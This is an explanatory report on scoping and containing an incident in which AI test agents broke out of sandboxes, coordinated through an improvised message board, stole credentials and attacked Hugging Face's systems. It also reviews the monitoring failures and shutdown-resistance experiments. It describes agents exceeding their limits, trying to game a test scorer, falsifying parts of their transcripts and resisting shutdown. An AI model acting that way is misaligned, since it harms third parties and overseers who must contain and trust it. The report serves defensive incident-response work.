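# Scoping an incident after an AI agent has had network access outside its limits

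## What responders have to find out, and how an AI agent differs from other intruders

When an AI agent has acted on a network outside its limits, responders have to find out what it touched, which credentials it obtained, and what may remain in the affected systems after it has been stopped. This part of incident response is called scoping. Security teams developed its methods for human intruders and malicious software, and now have to use them on agents as well. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

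### Basic terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to pursue a task. A run is one instance of an agent working on one task, and thousands of runs may be active at once. The harness is the software that passes the model's tool calls to real systems and returns the results. A transcript is the stored record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results during a run. Developers usually confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they can reach.

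Many sandboxes consist of containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run and keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. Containers often run only briefly, and anything a program kept only inside one, including evidence, disappears with it. A cluster is a group of machines that run containers under common management, so whoever administers the cluster can usually reach every container in it. Cloud providers control access largely through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or a program can take on for a time. Whoever takes on a role gets all of its permissions, including any they don't need.

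A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. A session token is a temporary credential that works until it expires or a system refuses it. Systems issue tokens with a signing key. Stealing a signing key is much worse than stealing a token, because whoever holds the key can make new valid tokens at will. Responders often check the control-plane log to see what somebody did with a credential. In this log, a cloud provider or cluster records administrative requests, including who asked for what, when, and with what result. A foothold is anything in a system that preserves or restores an intruder's access, such as an extra account, a plugin or a scheduled job.

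### Potential and actual blast radius

The blast radius of an incident can mean everything the incident affected (the actual radius) or everything the agent's access could have let it affect (the potential radius). Suppose an agent obtains a key to 40 storage buckets (a bucket is a cloud provider's unit of file storage), and the logs show that it read three. The potential radius is 40 buckets, and the actual radius is at least three.

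Most of the work is finding out whether the agent read more than those three buckets. If the logs show no reads of a bucket, it may not have been read, or read logging may have been off, so responders check the other 37 buckets one by one. Suppose 25 of them have complete read logs for the whole time the agent held the key, and the logs show no reads by that key. Responders can rule those out. The remaining 12 have no such logs, and the control-plane log can't show whether the agent read them. Responders therefore report three buckets read and 12 unknown, and treat all 15 as exposed. If one of the three buckets held a database password, the potential radius grows to include that database and any other passwords stored in it.

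Responders start from the larger figure because missing a stolen key is worse than replacing one the agent never used. An unnecessary replacement takes some work and may cause an outage, but a stolen key that still works lets the intruder keep its access. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a superficial search can lead an organisation to underestimate an incident, which may then continue indefinitely on other targets without its knowledge.

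While Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, it revoked the credentials it knew to be affected, began replacing a wider set as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apart from some operational records of search queries.

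The gap between the two radii can be very wide. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where, Axios reports, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Every secret the agents could read is in the potential radius, but responders still have to find out whether an agent copied, passed on or used each one. Most organisations would sensibly replace all the secrets before finishing that investigation. They would still need to finish it, because replacing a credential stops the old one from working but doesn't show what an agent had already done with it.

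### Where scoping sits in the response

NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, takes its definition of an incident from US federal law. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or one that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law or security policy. Every example in the guide involves "an attacker", but the definition does not require one. An agent leaving its sandbox in breach of policy is therefore an incident, even if the agent has damaged nothing and nobody meant it to leave.

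The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review that informed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then, mostly narrow in scope, and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so their revision arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is part of an organisation's ordinary risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Organisations use lessons from all six to improve continuously, without waiting for the incident to end.

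Scoping has no stage of its own in this scheme. It turns up in at least four places:

| Entry in the guide | Function | What responders do |
|---|---|---|
| DE.AE-04 | Detect | Estimate the impact and scope of suspicious events, then review and refine the estimate |
| RS.AN-03 | Respond | Determine the sequence of events and which assets each event involved |
| RS.AN-08 | Respond | Estimate and validate the incident's magnitude by searching known targets, and other potential ones, for signs of compromise and persistence |
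| RS.MI-02 | Respond | Identify all affected hosts and services within the organisation, so that staff can remedy every weakness |

The estimate begins before anyone has declared an incident, and responders keep revising it until they have removed the intruder. Under RS.MA-03, they weigh quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Watching an intruder for longer can reveal more of the blast radius, but Nelson and colleagues caution that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access.

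The evidence for each estimate comes from digital forensics. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), which NIST published as Special Publication 800-86, divides forensic work into four phases that are still useful.

In the collection phase, analysts list the possible sources of data and decide which to copy first, based on likely value, effort and volatility (how soon the data will vanish). They then check that each copy matches its original. In the examination phase, they pick out the relevant data, which might be five records in a day's firewall log of millions. In the analysis phase, they connect data from different sources. For example, a network sensor's log may link an event to a machine, the machine's audit log may link it to a user account, and a sensor on the machine may show what that account did. The last phase is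 reporting, in which analysts consider every plausible explanation where the evidence is incomplete.

According to the guide, a methodical analyst either reaches a conclusion that the data support or determines that no conclusion can yet be drawn. No conclusion can yet be drawn about the 12 buckets without logs, so it would be wrong for a report to count them as untouched.

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

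Much of the work is the same as for other intruders. SANS, a security training organisation, found in its debrief on the July intrusion that defenders used the standard playbook, but faster and on a larger scale than most teams have ever practised. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attack techniques were also ordinary, and what was new was that an agent combined them from start to finish without supervision. The differences that matter for scoping are mostly in how much evidence there is and who has it.

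The agent's transcript is the biggest help to investigators. After a human break-in, they work from traces of what the intruder did and infer the purpose. An agent's operator may also have the model's step-by-step reasoning, including what it was looking for and which routes it tried without success. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked from about 1,300 such transcripts. The raw reasoning, which firewall logs don't contain, let them show why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though the agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside the assigned task.

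The operator has the agent's transcripts, but the victim does not. When Hugging Face published its first account, it did not know which model had attacked it, and it had reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Transcripts can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified passages, all on a small scale, and their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

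The large number of runs mostly makes scoping harder. The same investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the July incident and some 700 that took part in the attack. Their developers had meant each agent to work alone. Tracing one run completely therefore accounts for only one of the 700. One run may also use a key minutes after another finds it, so responders assessing a key's exposure have to include every run that could have received it. The repetition helps a little, because where many runs report the same discovery to each other, responders may fill a gap in one transcript from another.

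Malicious software also spreads in many copies, and Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. The comparison holds for legal responsibility, which is Schneier's point, but it is weaker for scoping. Copies of a worm generally carry the same code, so an analyst who has examined one has a fair idea of what the rest can do and which traces to search for on other machines. Agents choose their steps as they go, so two runs may reach the same server and leave quite different traces on it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack proceeds linearly or needs continuous human direction. It adds that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately.

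SANS estimates, from research by MIT and the security companies Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. That ratio is a composite from other studies, not a measurement of the July incident, but if it is even roughly right, an agent could get as far in an hour as a person would in about two days. This speed favours containment in the trade-off that NIST's guide describes between observing an intruder and containing it. In the July incident, the agents issued about 20,000 commands and went from first reconnaissance to a full parallel attack in four days.

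People cannot read that much in the time available, so responders use AI to read the records. Hugging Face had language models reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate genuine impact from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first had to find a model that would do the job, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests full of real attack commands. The METR and Redwood investigators, who had six days on OpenAI's premises, also delegated heavily to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra told Axios that the investigators do not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. When responders rely on AI to determine the scope, people need to spot-check its findings against the original records,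 especially findings that nothing happened.

Agents also tend to hold credentials that somebody gave them. The difference is one of degree, since human intruders often use stolen passwords, but in this respect an agent is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar. OpenAI had given many of its agents one shared credential for the internal service that supplied their software packages. Sharing a credential breaks the middle link in the chain of evidence that NIST's forensic guide describes, because the log leads from the machine to an account that many agents use. Activity under a valid credential also looks like ordinary work, and SANS notes that the agents' early reconnaissance appeared as weak signals, each too small to trigger escalation.

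The credentials issued to the agent can give responders a head start, since the operator should have a list of them. Decoy credentials can also help because, as SANS points out, agents cannot easily tell them from valid ones. A decoy has no legitimate users, so any attempt to use one is strong evidence of where an intruder has been. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking decoys as a normal part of analysis.

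The last difference is the agent's aim, which may be only to finish a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. Responders can use the task to decide where to look first. In the July case, the names and files of the five customer datasets suggest a connection to the kind of security test the agents were taking.

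But it is a poor reason to stop looking. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test answers. A team that had searched only for copied answers would have started by looking for the wrong thing. An agent with a narrow task may also gather credentials unrelated to it, because any of them might help, and it can cause harm that doesn't serve its goal. OpenAI found that agents had passed portions of private data through public repositories, where other people could have found the data until someone removed it.

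## How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the extent of the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI began seeing signs of trouble in late May but underestimated the problem each time. Hugging Face knew in mid-July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was. On 20 July the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident, and its known extent kept growing for another five weeks.

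Most of the events involve Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and passes on software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in sandboxes could install software without connecting to the internet themselves. Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in a given piece of software. The dates and times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

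| Date (2026) | Known that day | Found later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents had been writing files to Artifactory since 20 April and leaving each other requests since 12 May |
| 27 June | Responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | Agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory since the previous evening |
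| 5 July | Agents had compromised Artifactory at administrator level | They had been using it to reach the internet since 26 May |
| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the known route and restarted its cybersecurity tests | The model behind most of the later attack had trained while agents had the message board and internet access |
| 8 July | OpenAI records no alert | Agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 and had a new message board by the afternoon |
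| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder and cut off its access | About 700 OpenAI agents took part, ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown model | The main model was an unreleased OpenAI prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | OpenAI's own agents were the intruders |
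| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents misusing its own research systems | Agents had left Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | Agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack |

### The early signals

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent's sandbox blocked. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could do this without breaking into anything because their shared credential for installing packages also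 let them write files.

On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Also on 26 May, some agents that did have access to the web found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay application on the site. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. This shows how hard it can be to say where an incident begins, because the same company's agents had misused accounts on the same site, though probably not as part of the same attack.

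On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research network, meaning something was checking for services it could connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. An ExploitGym agent is supposed to hack something, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working normally. But each task concerns one piece of software and does not involve scanning the research network. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created their own accounts, which responders did not find until 5 July. Responders already knew that agents were moving through Artifactory, so checking its list of administrators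 would have been a good next step.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. They concluded that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, a rebuilt copy was running without the known route to administrator rights, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed that day. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

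The repair suited a compromise of one service, which is how OpenAI then understood the incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the message board as a side effect, but agents made another by a different method on 8 July.

The service was rebuilt from a clean state, but the model still had behaviors it had learned in training. OpenAI had trained the prototype behind most of the later attack during the weeks when agents had the board and a way onto the internet. Its later review found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents and the probing of systems outside the task. A wider investigation on 5 July would have had to consider the model as well as the server.

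It is hard to judge how much difference the training made. Wijk and colleagues describe how agents noticed each other from traces of package downloads in Artifactory, and a model without that training could have noticed the same traces. They also found that agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the July board came from those 198. The restart therefore gave the agents the same reason to look for a way out, and they could still reach Artifactory.

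### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 50 of them found the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face had joined in by the afternoon of 11 July. The investigators estimate that about 60% of the board's messages and files related to the attack.

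These counts are probably somewhat low, because agents also used smaller boards and other channels. They leave out the earlier activity in training and the later break-in at OpenAI, which the investigators had not been asked to examine. Neither count is the total number of agents with unauthorised internet access from May to July.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained internal settings, including credentials, from one of the Hugging Face production workers that process datasets uploaded by users. They ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 that day. OpenAI says that within 13 hours of first running code there, they had gone from one worker to administrator-level or machine-level access in several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of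 at least one of the underlying machines.

The four private code repositories are a separate part of the damage, since an intruder can copy source code without running anything on the servers that use it. On 13 July, agents also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached a release. Responders therefore had to check whether the agents had altered code as well as copied it.

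According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

Hugging Face reported in its 16 July disclosure that there had been unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It knew the intruder had moved into several of its clusters over a weekend. It had checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering. The disclosure did not mention the private source code.

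The company was partly right about the intruder's identity. It thought the agents were running on software for security research, which was close to the truth. But it assumed that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run). It did not suggest that the intruder might have come from a developer's own test with deliberately reduced safeguards.

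Hugging Face also could not see how the incident began. On 27 July it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a passage that Schneier quotes, the company says it reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox, and the earliest action it recovered was at 02:28 on 9 July. The message board, the rebuilt server and the June alert were all inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face could not have dated the incident to May from its own evidence.

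### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. That same week, OpenAI's agents were moving further into its own research network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the enquiry to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

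At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from cloud roles associated with Artifactory. Investigators linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon. At that point they had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. OpenAI says the break-in that triggered the alert did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, so the company discovered its part in that attack while investigating a different break-in.

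The connection came through an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Investigators found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file there, and they traced the file to the account of a user whose credential had leaked publicly. From 9 to 13 July, agents had used the account as a staging area for stolen credentials and the files they needed for their attacks.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face also reported finding the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

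None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. The agents held credentials that Hugging Face's intruder had also taken, but two intruders can obtain the same credentials, especially when agents leave them in public places. The staging account was stronger evidence because both companies had found it independently, but its password had leaked too, so somebody else could have been using it. The hostname pointed to a particular server inside OpenAI's research environment. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to produce all three matches in the same few days.

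The companies could easily compare their evidence once each had something specific to check. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked a general question about its data. On 20 July, it had a list of credentials that Hugging Face could check against the ones it had replaced. OpenAI does not say when the hostname first appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, or whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it as OpenAI's before the companies compared their evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI took nine days to find out, counting from the agents' first entry on 11 July.

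### What the companies learned after 20 July

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an attack across its own research environment and Hugging Face's production systems. A week later, it reported that agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services. They had used one to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They had only read from the other two and had not used them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

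Hugging Face had to correct one of the additions almost at once. After Reuters reported that agents had entered the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company, Hugging Face clarified that they had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had entered an unsecured application that one of the company's customers was running on Modal's platform. The difference determines who has to respond, because a compromise of the platform itself could have exposed all of Modal's customers.

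OpenAI also revised the start date. At Black Hat on 5 August, it traced the message board back to May. Three weeks later, it wrote in its technical report that the first file agents are known to have written to Artifactory dated from 20 April. That file gives investigators an earlier date from which to check the records, though it does not show that an attack was under way in April.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines still disagree on some times. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction puts the first command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI says its agents first confirmed such control of the Modal customer's application at 11:34 that day. If these entries concern the same sandbox, at least one of the timelines is missing several hours of activity or has its times wrong.

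OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it was still updating in September. It now regards the break-in as the result of models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. This widens the scope of the investigation, because responders looking for a misaligned model have to check its other runs, including any that never touched the compromised server.

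### Why OpenAI scoped the early alerts too narrowly

OpenAI's explanation is largely about internal communication. A team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or why it mattered. OpenAI adds in the technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but used "should have" in a post published the same day.

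This explains the response on 5 July fairly well. The leaders knew about the compromised service but not about the agents' earlier conduct, so they repaired the service. It does not explain 27 June, when the responders judged that the run could continue even though they had the important facts. They had found the message board themselves and knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network. Their finding apparently still had not reached the leaders a week later.

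OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had established that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough.

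OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, and another would have helped only if they had then investigated what else the agents had done.

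Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's explanation of the missed signals. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's investigation process, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing its detection and response before the attack. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents may show why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

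## Stopping every running copy of the agent

Responders cannot finish scoping an incident while any copy of the agent is running, because that copy may take another key or enter another system after they have listed what was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, OpenAI reports, agents read the 956 secrets (14:43), took full control of a machine in a cloud cluster (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48). A scope drawn up at the time of the alert would have missed all three.

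Stopping only some of the runs may not end an intrusion. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed these runs. It was almost certainly not OpenAI's response to the attack, because the company had not yet noticed it. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code about 23 hours later.

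### Finding and halting the runs

Responders first need a list of everything that could still act as the agent. Active runs are the easiest to find, since the operator's software launched them. A run may also have subagents, which are extra processes a model starts to share out its work. Ending the main run does not necessarily end them.

Runs can also restart automatically. In the July tests, containers often crashed and reset, and their agents could carry on from an earlier point, so a dead container is weak evidence that a run is over. OpenAI also launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the message board. Responders should block new launches before halting old runs, because otherwise new runs may start faster than they can stop them.

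The list also has to cover related versions of the model. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's unreleased prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory, using material that earlier agents had left there. Stopping only the two models that attacked Hugging Face would have left those agents running.

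Stopping every copy of an agent doesn't always mean stopping every copy of its model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The Sol agents in the attack ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This result supports leaving the product running, but responders did not have it on 20 July because OpenAI created the test after the incident.

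Halting thousands of runs takes time, so it makes sense to cut their network access first, at a point the agents cannot change. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points to OpenAI's cloud systems. The next day, responders blocked the creation of new entry points and initially denied all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes.

An agent without network access is still running. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one mistook the errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for the service to recover. Another considered making a new token to replace one that had expired, and a third posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked. If responders cut off agents one at a time, the first can warn the others, so it is better to cut them all off at once.

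Responders then have to confirm that the activity has stopped, using systems the agents could not have altered. An agent needs its model for every step, so the service that runs the model should show whether any version is still receiving requests. Records from the network's edge can show whether traffic has stopped.

Evidence that the agents have stopped is stronger when two organisations' records agree. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues saw in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access then. The checks need to continue for some time, because a waiting agent produces little activity. They also need to cover any scripts the agents left behind, which can run without a model.

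### Stopping at once or watching longer

An operator has less to gain from watching an AI agent than from watching a human intruder, because investigators can read the agent's transcripts after stopping it. A victim without transcripts might learn more by waiting, but the intruder keeps its access in the meantime. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let a run continue after tracing the port sweep to it, and there is no sign that they learned anything useful from the extra time. That is only one case, but an operator with good transcripts should stop the agent by default.

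Saving evidence is a better reason for a short delay, since anything stored only inside a container disappears with it. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, responders can often freeze it, copy its memory and then shut it down, which stops the agent without losing the evidence. They should also check that the transcript is stored elsewhere, because a careless shutdown could erase part of it. Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because container resets had removed it.

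OpenAI preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them. Deleting them without preserving them would have stopped the exposure but lost one of the main links between the two investigations.

Locking away the model also prevents investigators from studying it. Wijk and colleagues could not question the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible while the company was still looking for running copies. Testing a preserved copy later, without tools or network access, might help to explain the model's behaviour.

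### OpenAI's shutdown from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI first shut down the test that had triggered the alert, then the model behind most of the attack. It eventually extended the shutdown to derivative models and other checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began halting active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | Some new runs could still start |
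| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym completely, ended six groups of containers that agents had created, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages | Other work using the same model family |
| 23 July | Had reports that all work using the family had ended, and locked its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | At least one checkpoint that nobody had identified |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main prototype and its derivatives | The same checkpoint |
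| 29 July | Found and shut down the checkpoint | OpenAI reports no others |

Staff found the checkpoint six days after the reported shutdown of the whole family. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic" but does not say what it was doing, how staff found it or whether it had taken part in the attack. It may have been harmless, but the report of 23 July was wrong, and anyone who had relied on it to finish scoping the incident would have stopped too early.

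It is also unclear why the prototype was still being trained or used on 25 July if all the family's work had ended two days earlier. The later step may have covered work that the first report did not count. Either way, checking a list of known jobs is a poor test of whether a model has stopped. It is better to look for requests to any copy of its weights, including unlisted copies, and to treat even a few requests as a failure.

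OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI says it also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It did not let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically, and now reviews each kind of work separately before restarting it.

The company's newer rules should make the first stop faster. The company aims to have its monitors of models' reasoning notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

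On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But a separate security tool raised that alert, so the rule would help in a similar case only if OpenAI also applied it to such alerts.

OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. Its description does not mention searching by model version, which responders needed to find the last checkpoint. The tool should include that search if "type of agent" does not already cover it.

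### Experiments on shutdown resistance

A model shows shutdown resistance when it prevents or delays being switched off. Much of the evidence comes from an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, introduced in 2025. A model works on a series of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will shut down its machine. The researchers record whether it interferes with the shutdown to keep working. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests, despite an instruction to allow it. Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown mechanism.

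Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
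| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini did not comply at once despite advance instructions to allow shutdown, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

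The 7% figure covers only the shutdowns where Gemini complied immediately. The researchers counted every other response as a failure, but not all of these were sabotage. The model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Google DeepMind's stricter measure is more useful for incident response, because an agent that takes a moment to save its work may be passing it to another agent.

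Palisade later tested 13 models and, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and some situations, and may be hard to eliminate there. The paper suggests that most of the results for 12 of the models could instead be evidence against widespread resistance. This seems fair, but good results for most models are little help to a responder whose model is an exception.

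Small changes in the wording and position of an instruction to allow shutdown also affect how often models resist. BlueDot Impact published a smaller replication on o4-mini, with 100 runs per condition instead of Palisade's 1,000, and found resistance in about 15% of runs even though the system prompt included such an instruction. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models in Palisade's study were consistently more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, where developers might expect it to carry more weight than in a user's message.

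Palisade does not accept that ambiguity fully explains why the models resist shutdown. Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”* quotes the group as saying it still has no robust explanation. One reader of Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the models behave as if a hidden grader will score them on finishing the task. That fits the July incident quite well, since many of the agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer.

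A commenter on Google DeepMind's post had a different objection, that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown. Clear instructions, on this view, may outweigh those reasons only for now. One of the researchers replied that the results can be explained without such a general tendency, because each model had a specific task that the shutdown would interrupt. The disagreement matters for future models, but under either explanation an agent might not stop when a responder tries to shut it down.

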